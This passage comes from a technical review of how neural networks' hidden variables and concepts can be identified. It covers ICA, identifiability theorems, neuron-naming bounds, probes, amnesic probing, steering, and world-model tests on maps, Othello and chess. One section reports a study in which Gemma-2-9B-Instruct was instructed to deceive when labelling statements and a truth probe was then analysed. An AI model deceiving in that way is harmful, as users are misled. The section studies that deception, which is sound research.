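They also applied ICA to a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. A classifier then predicted whether a gene had been disrupted in cells from plates held out of training. For experiments on the gene MTOR, the score was 0.690 after rescaling alone, 0.705 after ICA and 0.679 after a random rotation, where 0.5 is chance. All three versions contain the same information, so the differences come from the choice of axes. The ICA axes are more useful for this classifier, but the true hidden variables in these images are unknown, so the test cannot show that ICA found them.

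Scores for recovered variables can mislead even on synthetic data. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) points out that every such score assumes something about how the true variables are distributed, how many there are compared with the learned ones, and which transformations count as harmless. If an assumption is wrong, the score can be high when the variables are not identifiable or low when they are, and more data will not correct the error.

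### Recovering true concepts by comparing classes

Independence is a strong assumption, because real concepts tend to occur together. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) instead uses differences between known classes. In its model, an unknown one-to-one function turns hidden concepts into an observation such as an image. Each class influences some of the concepts, and the concepts are independent given the class. For example, wings and feathers usually occur together, but the class "bird" may fully explain why.

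Their example compares sharks, which are predators with sleek bodies, and turtles, which have shells. Both live in the ocean. Suppose a learned model gives the same distribution of images for every class as the true process, and has no more links between classes and concepts than the true process has. Then, under some further conditions on how the classes affect the concepts, the concepts found only in sharks are separate from all the turtle concepts, meaning that the learned variables for "predator" and "sleek body" do not change when "ocean" or "shell" changes.

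This comparison may still leave "predator" and "sleek body" mixed. A third class of sleek but harmless ocean animals would separate them. If the classes differ in enough ways, every concept that depends on the class is identifiable. The learner then recovers each concept as a separate variable, though their order and scales are unknown, and the scales may be non-linear. If the classes differ enough for only some concepts, those are still identifiable.

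Zheng and colleagues rely on diversity in the data to recover the true concepts, whereas diversity in the linear theorem is a property of the trained model and leads only to agreement between models. To get their result, they assume that the learner has a generative model of the right form with as few links as possible. Their theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary classifier, which only has to tell sharks from turtles and could do so from the shell alone.

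### Enough dimensions, or few active concepts

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies ordinary classifiers. They suppose that *n* hidden variables *z* determine the label probabilities through a softmax of *W z*, for some matrix *W*. The rank of *W*, written *n*′, is the number of independent directions in *z* that affect the label. The network's only input is a one-to-one but possibly very complicated function of *z*, and its last representation has *m* dimensions.

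If *m* is at least *n*′, every network that minimises the expected loss has a representation of the form *A z* + ν(*z*), where *A* is a matrix and the head ignores ν(*z*). The part the head uses is therefore linear in the true hidden variables. As in the linear theorem, this is because equal probabilities force equal logits, and the true logits are linear in *z*. The remainder ν(*z*) can be any function, like the unused coordinate that we can append to a parity network.

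If *m* is smaller than *n*′, the network cannot reproduce the true probabilities, and the best representation is generally non-linear. Zhou and Klindt tested this with *n*′ = 8. With two, four or six dimensions, a non-linear encoder came closer to the true probabilities than a linear one. With eight or ten, both came close to a perfect fit.

Much of the result depends on assuming that the log-odds are linear in the hidden variables. Under this assumption, a particular set of variables counts as the true one. After a non-linear change of variables, the new variables would describe the world equally well, but the network's representation would no longer be linear in them. Some natural concepts do not fit the assumption. If the label is the XOR of two hidden bits, no weighted sum of the bits separates equal pairs from unequal ones.

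Recovering *A z* still leaves the hidden variables mixed. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions under which they can be separated. In one, the hidden variables are non-negative and follow exponential distributions within each class, the network has exactly *n* = *n*′ = *m* non-negative units with a fixed variance, and training favours small activations. Each unit must then represent a single hidden variable.

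Two independent hidden variables, each with mean 1 and variance 1, show why. A unit that represents one of them has a mean square activation of 1² + 1 = 2. A unit that mixes them equally, with weights of 0.707 to keep the variance at 1, has a mean of 1.414 and a mean square activation of 3. A negative weight would lower the mean but sometimes make the activation negative, which the non-negativity constraint rules out. In simulations, units aligned with single variables when both the hidden variables and the activations were non-negative, but only after long training. They stayed mixed when activations were unrestricted.

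The other route allows more hidden variables than dimensions, but requires that at most *k* of them are non-zero at once and that any 2*k* columns of the matrix that compresses them are linearly independent. Two different assignments of values to the variables then cannot produce the same compressed vector. If they did, the matrix would send their difference to zero, which linear independence rules out because the difference has at most 2*k* non-zero entries.

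For example, suppose three hidden variables are observed only through two measurements, *z*₁ + *z*₃ and *z*₂ + *z*₃, and only one variable is nonzero at a time. If both measurements are 2, the third variable must be 2 and the others zero. If two variables could be nonzero together, *z*₁ = *z*₂ = 2 with *z*₃ = 0 would fit equally well.

Zhou and Klindt prove that the trained network's matrix *A* inherits this property, and they offer this result as an explanation of why sparse autoencoders find interpretable features. But the calculation in the example requires knowing the two measurements, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn the matrix and the active variables together. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether separate runs of a sparse autoencoder will agree.

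### From unlimited to finite data

Most of these theorems assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The definitions of near-identifiability refer only to exact minimisers of the expected loss, and Nelson and colleagues leave finite samples and imperfect training to later work. Zheng and colleagues assume equal distributions, which maximum likelihood reaches only in the limit of large samples. The error ε in these results measures how far two optimal representations can differ and does not account for having too few examples.

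A finite-sample version of the linear theorem would need two steps. The first would show that, with enough examples, two trained models have nearly the same output distribution. The second would show that nearly equal distributions imply similar representations. Learning theory can often prove the first step in terms of expected loss. When the true distribution belongs to the model class, the excess loss equals a KL divergence, but the second step fails under this measure because a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations.

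A lower limit on the probabilities connects the two steps. Suppose every label has a probability of at least 1% in both models. The bound of Nielsen and colleagues then allows the squared logit distance to be up to about 8,500 times the KL divergence. Guaranteeing a squared distance of at most 0.1 would therefore require a KL divergence of about 0.00001.

Finite-sample guarantees exist for some simpler models. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) study a model in which hidden variables influence one another and a mixing matrix combines them into the observed data. The data come from several environments, each with an unknown intervention on some of the hidden variables. They give explicit guarantees for recovering the hidden variables, the mixing matrix, the causal graph and the targets of the interventions.

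The number of interventions only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of hidden variables, and their targets don't need careful design. A logarithmic number is plausible because ten interventions can give each of 1,024 variables a different pattern of being changed or left alone. The guarantee requires linear mixing and data from the different environments, and a network trained by gradient descent on a single labelled dataset meets neither condition.

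## Naming the concept that a unit or direction represents

To name what a trained network's activations represent, an observer keeps the network fixed and searches a list of concepts for the one that best matches some part of it. This is a problem of learning from finite data, as is training, in which the learner searches for a network that matches a fixed concept.

A unit is one number in a layer's activations, and a direction is a weighted sum of units. Each gives one number per input. To name the concept it represents, an observer runs the network on a set of probing inputs, obtains a label for every input and every concept, and picks the concept whose labels are most similar to the activations. Network Dissection, an early method for image classifiers, uses labels that people have drawn onto regions of images. CLIP-Dissect gets its labels from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text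 describes an image.

### A guarantee for the best match

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyze how far the observer can trust the highest-scoring concept. The simplest measure of similarity is accuracy, the fraction of inputs on which the unit is active and the concept is present, or neither. The observer counts a unit as active when its activation is above some threshold. By Hoeffding's inequality, for a single concept chosen in advance, the accuracy measured on *n* random inputs differs from the true accuracy by *r* or more with probability at most 2e^(−2*nr*²).

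But the observer picks the best of |*C*| candidates, and a poor candidate may win by luck. The probability that at least one of the measured accuracies is off by *r* or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2|*C*|e^(−2*nr*²). This step, called a union bound, also gives the PAC bound for a finite class. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for *r* gives the error radius:

*r* = √(ln(2|*C*|/δ) / (2*n*))

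With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 10.6 and *r* is about 0.023, so with 95% probability all 1,000 measured accuracies are within 0.023 of their true values. The true accuracy of the concept that measured highest is then at most 0.046 below that of the best concept on the list, because its measured accuracy may be up to 0.023 too high and the best concept's up to 0.023 too low. A list of 20,000 concepts would increase *r* only to 0.026.

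Another common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random input without it. AUROC is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The radius for AUROC is the one above divided by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the fraction of probing inputs that have the concept. If ρ is 0.1%, only ten of the 10,000 inputs have the concept, and the radius is 0.73, which is too wide for the guarantee to be useful.

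### Rare concepts

Even with a small radius for accuracy, the observer can choose the wrong concept for a unit that is rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the images that contain a zebra, which are one in a thousand. "Zebra" then has an accuracy of 100%. "Lighthouse", which applies to a different one in a thousand, has an accuracy of 99.8%, because it is wrong only on the zebras and the lighthouses. The difference of 0.002 is far smaller than 0.046, so the observer could still choose "lighthouse" under the guarantee.

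The observer would need about 5.3 million inputs for the bound to exclude "lighthouse". With AUROC, "zebra" scores 1 and "lighthouse" about 0.5, so a radius of 0.25 is enough, which takes about 85,000 inputs if all the candidates are this rare. A third measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of inputs that both have the concept and activate the unit by the number that do at least one of the two. "Zebra" scores 1 and "lighthouse" 0, and about 21,000 inputs are enough. Yan and colleagues suggest changing the measure when AUROC converges slowly on a rare concept, but the measure with the smallest radius can also be the one that separates the candidates least.

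Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compare measures by how well they detect names that are too broad or too narrow. In their example, a unit is active on pets, and the six images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In many studies, people see only the images that activate a unit most and judge whether a name fits them. By that measure, "animal" does as well as "pet". If we instead measure the share of the concept's images that activate the unit, "dog" does as well as "pet". Intersection over union (IoU) gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal".

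They then tested the measures on real units in vision and language models. For each unit, they took the correct concept's labels and either deleted a random half of the positive labels or doubled their number by adding random ones. A good measure should give the damaged labels a lower score. They also checked how well each measure ranks correct names above wrong ones for units with known concepts, such as a classifier's output units. In the last column, 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.

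| Measure | Score falls when labels are missing | Score falls when labels are added | Ranking of known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% of units | 70% of units | 0.72 |
| AUROC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |

Accuracy does badly because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, and these inputs dominate the score. Correlation does best, but Yan and colleagues have no formula for its error radius. In their experiments, the error in correlation fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as it did for the other measures.

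### Resampling the probing inputs

Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate, from a single probing set, whether another set would have produced a different name. They draw *K* new datasets from the original one, each of the same size and with repetition allowed, and run the naming method on each. Starting with the most frequent name, they then add names to a set of candidate concepts until the set accounts for a chosen share of the runs.

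Their coverage theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept. It assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true similarity to the unit exceeds every other concept's by at least a margin Δ. A single run can then pick the wrong concept only if some measured similarity is off by Δ/2 or more. When similarity is measured by accuracy, the probability of such an error, *p*, is at most 2|*C*|e^(−*n*Δ²/2) by the union bound. With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.7% for a margin of 0.05 and 67% for a margin of 0.04. For a margin of 0.03 it exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative.

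Suppose the candidate set accounts for *k* of the *K* runs. The right concept can be missing from the set only if it won at most *K* − *k* runs. If the runs were independent, the probability that the set contains it would therefore be at least

Σ C(*K*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*K*−*i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k* − 1,

where C(*K*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *K*. The published formula stops the sum at *K* − *k* − 1, but the steps of the proof lead to *k* − 1.

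A more serious problem is that the runs are not independent. With *K* = 100 and *k* = 95, the right concept only has to win six runs to enter the set, so the formula gives near certainty even when *p* is 67%. That would be correct if each run used fresh inputs, but all the resamples come from the same 10,000. If these include ten very atypical zebras, every resample has the same flaw, and a wrong name could win all 100 runs. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the stated coverage for an ordinary bootstrap. The procedure is still a reasonable way to measure how much the name depends on the sample.

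On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the most frequent name was chosen in 79.2% of the runs on average with Network Dissection and 66.9% with CLIP-Dissect. Network Dissection tended to give concrete names, while CLIP-Dissect sometimes gave abstract ones such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Results for two other classifiers show that neither method is always more stable.

| Network | Method | Share of runs won by the top name | Names needed to cover 90% of runs |
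|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |

A stable name can still be wrong if the list of candidates lacks the right one. Yan and colleagues give the example of a unit in a chest X-ray classifier that seems to represent lung opacity but responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. If "hospital marking" is not on the list, the method may choose "lung opacity" in every run. Many units may have no single right name. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small part of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind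 its lower activations are often very different from those behind its highest ones. They therefore describe neurons by combinations of concepts, which makes the list of candidates much longer.

### Training a probe

To probe a network, a researcher starts with a concept and looks for a direction that matches it. The researcher freezes the network, records its representation of each labelled input, and trains a probe to predict the label from that representation. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so its weights define a direction. Other probes are small neural networks with hidden layers.

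High accuracy on new inputs shows that the label is predictable from the representation, but the probe may have learned part of the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task. The probes in the paper predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

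| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the grammar task, but the large one is almost as accurate on the nonsense task, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes each word easier to recognise.

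*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes an assumption behind using control tasks as a test, that only the probe itself can learn a random task. A representation that identifies the word already contains everything the control task needs except the arbitrary list of tags. The paper describes a probe that scores 74.48% on a control task of this kind, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper favour it.

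Control tasks also have to test for the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

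Even an accurate and selective probe may measure a mixture of concepts. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof. Let *T* be the target concept and *N* some other property, each either 0 or 1, and let the probe's score be *T* + 0.5*N*. The score is 1 or 1.5 for inputs with the target concept and 0 or 0.5 for inputs without it. It therefore has a perfect AUROC for *T*, just as *T* itself does, but it changes whenever *N* changes.

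Klein then looked for such mixtures in probes of two language models. One target was whether a restaurant review praises the service, and the other property was whether it praises the food. The two agreed in 90% of the training data. People had edited some reviews to change only the opinion of the food. For Qwen2.5-7B, nine probes were statistically equivalent to the best in AUROC. Across these nine, the food edits moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average score gap between good and bad service.

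When food and service were uncorrelated in the training data, the average shift for near-best probes fell to between 2% and 28%, so the correlation in the probe's own training set was a large part of the problem. Researchers with labels for the other property can also remove it from the representation before training the probe. For a probe that distinguishes surgeons from nurses, this cut the effect of changing the person's gender from 22% of the gap to 7%, with no meaningful loss of AUROC. Klein's tests cover only properties that someone has already identified.

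### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can find a concept that the network never uses. In the parity network that also stores the last symbol, deleting the stored symbol would not change any of the network's answers. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether real networks use a property by removing it from a representation and measuring how much worse the network becomes at its task.

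To remove a property, researchers train a linear probe for it and project the representation onto the subspace that does not affect the probe's output. For a probe with a single direction *v* of length 1, this replaces the representation *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*. They then train a new probe on the result and repeat until no linear probe predicts the property better than always guessing the most common label. Removing many directions would damage any network, so they also remove the same number of random directions as a control.

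They applied the method to the final layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Before any removal, BERT gave the right word about 94% of the time when that word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
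| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes can detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information does not harm BERT's word predictions. BERT may use it in earlier layers, or not at all. Parts of speech clearly matter. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations matter too, but their evidence for this is weak, because they removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 destroys almost everything. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal.

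Newer methods remove a property with less damage to the rest of the representation. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares two of them with the repeated projections of Elazar and colleagues. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more harm than the repeated projections, so those cases gave no evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with either newer method.

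### Editing a direction

Besides removal, researchers can edit a representation by adding a multiple of a direction to push the network towards a concept, or by copying in activations from another input. If the output changes as expected for that concept, this is evidence that the network uses the direction. The evidence is stronger if random directions have little effect and the output remains coherent.

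Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used such edits to analyze a probe for truth. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to deceive when labeling factual statements "True" or "False". They then decomposed its activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to express activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

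Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing an equally large set that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

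The shared features had a larger effect partly because the researchers chose features that the answer was sensitive to. The weak effect of the probe-only features is more informative, because it shows that a probe can rely on a feature that the model hardly uses. The edits also didn't make the model answer truthfully. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct.

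*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar separation in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, where the features that cause a probe's score largely differ from those that drive the text the model produces. A probe can also fail to show where a concept has its effect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on all 4,096 activations reaches its maximum score at every layer of Chameleon-7B. Interventions along a single direction show the location most clearly, with the largest effect at layer 5.

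In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar and Prasad (2026) study shapes, such as circles and helices, that represent numbers inside language models. They separate four claims that researchers often draw from one probe: that a concept is decodable, that its representations form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to this concept and not to a related one, and that the output depends on it. Nearly every concept they tested was decodable, but the directions for different concepts overlapped substantially. Editing only the shape had about 61% of the effect of editing everything the probe reads.

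### Isolating concepts that occur together

Most tests of this kind examine one concept at a time. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested several together, using sentences generated from a grammar so that every label was known. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). There were 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. By repeating some of the training sentences, they could control how often two values, such as "science" and "positive", occurred together.

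They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained linear probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations. To score a method, they found the feature or probe output that correlated best with each concept and averaged these correlations. Probes did best until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9, which is unsurprising since probes get the labels and SAEs do not. Their scores began to fall earlier, after 0.5. One kind of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, kept a steady score even at a correlation of 1.

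Most SAE features were informative about only one concept, which suggests that the SAEs had separated the concepts well. But each concept was spread over many features, and predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten of them.

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one concept without affecting the others. They took the SAE feature that correlated best with a concept value, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept. Selectivity here is the size of the effect on the intended value divided by the sum of the effects on all values of the other three concepts. The table gives averages for weak and strong correlation between the two chosen concepts.

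| Kind of SAE | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect is roughly 40% as large as the intended one. Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently reduce selectivity.

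Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with *R*² between 0.98 and 1, so the features did not interfere with one another. Instead, each feature affected several concepts. A feature's correlation with a concept depends on how the earlier layers compute the feature, whereas the effect of changing it depends on how the later layers use it. Training an SAE to reconstruct activations does not constrain that effect.

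These steering results apply only to SAE features, because the researchers did not steer with the probes' directions. They measured the effects with probes instead of examining generated text. An activation of five times the normal maximum may also push a model into states it never reaches without steering.

### Is it an airplane detector?

Network Dissection found a unit that matched "airplane" in a network whose training labels were only types of scene, such as "airfield" and "hangar". The network seems to have learned about airplanes without anyone labelling them. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz objects that this description depends on a human interpreter, since the network may only register a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane.

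The objection adapts W. V. O. Quine's argument that reference is indeterminate. In Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and cannot tell from such occasions whether the word means "rabbit" or "part of a rabbit". A finite set of images likewise fits many descriptions. Räz adds Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation on a list may be false because the true one is not on the list. The coverage theorem of Yan and colleagues avoids this problem only by assuming that the list includes the true explanation.

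Räz doubts whether current methods can reliably tell which concept a network has learned, but he does not conclude that networks lack concepts. On his account, having a concept requires certain abilities but not consciousness. A network has a concept to the extent that it sorts instances correctly and captures how the concept relates to others, such as that cats have fur and four legs. He accepts that there is evidence that networks do both.

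One of his two partial remedies is to combine methods that work in different ways. For example, an observer could train a linear classifier on images of airplanes, and separately generate an artificial image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. If both results indicate "airplane", the name is more credible. But the methods may share a weakness, because a person still has to interpret the artificial image and may well see an airplane in a picture of a shiny tube with bars.

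The other remedy is synthetic data with labels for intermediate concepts, such as body parts in pictures of animals, so that researchers can check a naming method against known answers. The sentences of Mueller and colleagues are an example. Labels chosen in advance help only with the concepts they cover, so they don't help with a pattern that people have no word for.

Experiments can also settle many particular cases. An observer can test whether a unit represents "airplane" or "shiny tube with bars" by showing the network a matt-black glider and a steel pipe behind a railing, since each fits only one of the descriptions. The string 10 separates parity from last bit in the same way, and Klein's edited reviews also work like this. Such tests can rule out only the rival descriptions that someone has thought of. If two descriptions agreed on every possible input, no test of the unit's activations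 could distinguish them, and either would predict equally well when the unit will be active.

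## Tests with a known hidden state

Researchers can avoid much of the guesswork about what a network has learned by choosing an automaton and training the network on data from it. They then know the true state after every symbol and can check whether the network represents it. The training signal from one automaton can be a label for every state, the next symbol of a string, or a reward that depends on the final state. Networks learn the states much more reliably from some of these signals than from others.

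### Two tests for next-symbol prediction

Language models learn by predicting the next symbol, and the simplest check is whether their predictions are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* gives an example of how little this check can establish. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but in more than 99% of positions it cannot make an illegal move. Two positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a move is legal in one and illegal in the other.

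The paper's two tests therefore use longer continuations. The compression test takes two strings that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two strings that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the suffixes that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these suffixes that the model finds, and precision is the share of the suffixes it finds that are correct.

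Suppose every training string has an even number of 1s, followed by a stop symbol. The stop symbol is then legal only in the even state. The strings 1 and 10 both lead to the odd state, so a model that has learned parity rejects the stop symbol after both. A model that has learned to track only the last bit accepts it after 10 but not after 1, so it fails the compression test.

Language models give every symbol some probability, so the researchers count a symbol as accepted if its probability is above 1%. In the compression test, they sample 30 continuations for each pair of strings and fail the pair if there is a single disagreement, so a larger sample could lower the score but not raise it.

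### Street maps and Othello

The main experiment uses a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training string gives a start and a destination, followed by compass directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination. The researchers trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes with random variation in street lengths to imitate traffic, and on random routes.

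| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models look almost perfect in the first two columns. The model trained on random routes also distinguishes different states, but half the time it accepts different continuations after two routes to the same state. When the researchers compared only the next turn, this model scored 100% on compression, so its errors appear only beyond the next turn.

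The low recall of the other two models is harder to interpret. Shortest routes never include legal turns that lead away from the destination, so even a perfect model of those routes would reject such turns. The result shows that the models did not learn the street map from their training data, but they may still have learned the data well. Random routes are a fairer test because they include every kind of legal turn.

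The missing knowledge has practical effects. The researchers replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones and checked whether it could still reach the destination. With 10% of turns replaced, the model trained on shortest routes succeeded on 8% of trips, and the one trained on random routes succeeded on every trip. With 75% replaced, the random-route model still succeeded on 74% of trips.

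The effect of training data is stronger in Othello. A transformer trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. Next-symbol prediction can therefore teach a model almost all the states of a complicated system if the data cover its legal moves widely enough.

The researchers also tested language models from 2024 on logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a complete set of clues, but scored only 0.21 on compression when the clues allowed several arrangements. The highest compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

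### Longer training and stronger tests

Short training probably caused part of the failure on the street map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer on the random routes for six passes instead of one, and it reached 0.65 on compression. They then added a second training loss, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next internal vector from its current vector and the next symbol. This imitates the transitions of a DFA. Compression rose to 0.71, and success with 75% detours rose from 85% to 95%.

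Teoh and colleagues prove that if both losses reach their ideal values, the vector contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future, but it may contain other information as well. For example, a parity network that counts 1s modulo four satisfies both conditions, so the theorem does not guarantee that strings with the same state have the same vector.

Another weakness of the original tests is their arbitrary 1% threshold. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by checking only the model's most probable move. They trained 24 transformers on chess games. An adversary played white against each model, always choosing the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

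On ordinary games, the models with the most training data predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time, but the adversary found errors in all 24 models. A model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of the adversary's games. A model trained on 16 million human games did so in just under 40% of games that began with openings from its training data and in 86% of those that began with 60 random moves. It had apparently learned from the human games to stay in familiar positions, which hid its errors.

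Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board from the models' vectors. In one set of games, the adversary tried to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. About 81% of the illegal moves by the model trained on human games were illegal even on the board that the probe recovered. The vector therefore often contained enough information to rule out the move, but the model did not use it in its prediction. Training the probe and the model together made little difference to the number of illegal moves.

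### Testing what a network learns next

A network that represents the true states should easily learn new facts about them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1, and training the network further on a few labelled strings. They then check whether the network gives the same label to other strings that lead to the same state, and whether it can give different labels to different states.

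In the simplest task, a marker on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put, and cannot move past either end. After training on sequences of moves, every network predicted legal moves 100% of the time. The networks were then scored on whether they treated sequences ending at the same position alike, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM scored 0.78. On Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71.

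The networks tended to group states that allow the same next moves. The three middle positions on the line all allow a step in either direction, so only a longer sequence can distinguish them. For example, two steps to the left are legal from the third position but not from the second. This grouping suggests why legal predictions are weak evidence that a network represents the state. However, a low score does not prove that the state is missing. A parity network that also stores the last symbol could use that symbol to fit the new labels, and would then generalise wrongly even though it represents parity.

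Other tests examine the activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies transformers that write out their intermediate steps, and measures compression and distinction by how much the sets of active neurons overlap. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses probes to study how language models track objects that move between boxes. The probes could not recover the contents of all the boxes from the last word's activations, which suggests that the models gather information about a box when it is queried. But a transformer could have a complete record that isn't all in the last word's activations.

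### Rewarding an agent that cannot see the state

A reinforcement learning agent receives rewards, but isn't told which actions were right. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) investigates whether such an agent learns the hidden state that determines its reward. Each episode is a string of 4 to 32 symbols that moves a known automaton from state to state. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability ½, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps remain, but never the state. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.

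In the parity task, the agent chooses only about half of the symbols but must make the total number of 1s even. The visible symbols fully determine the state, so a network could always compute it by counting the 1s.

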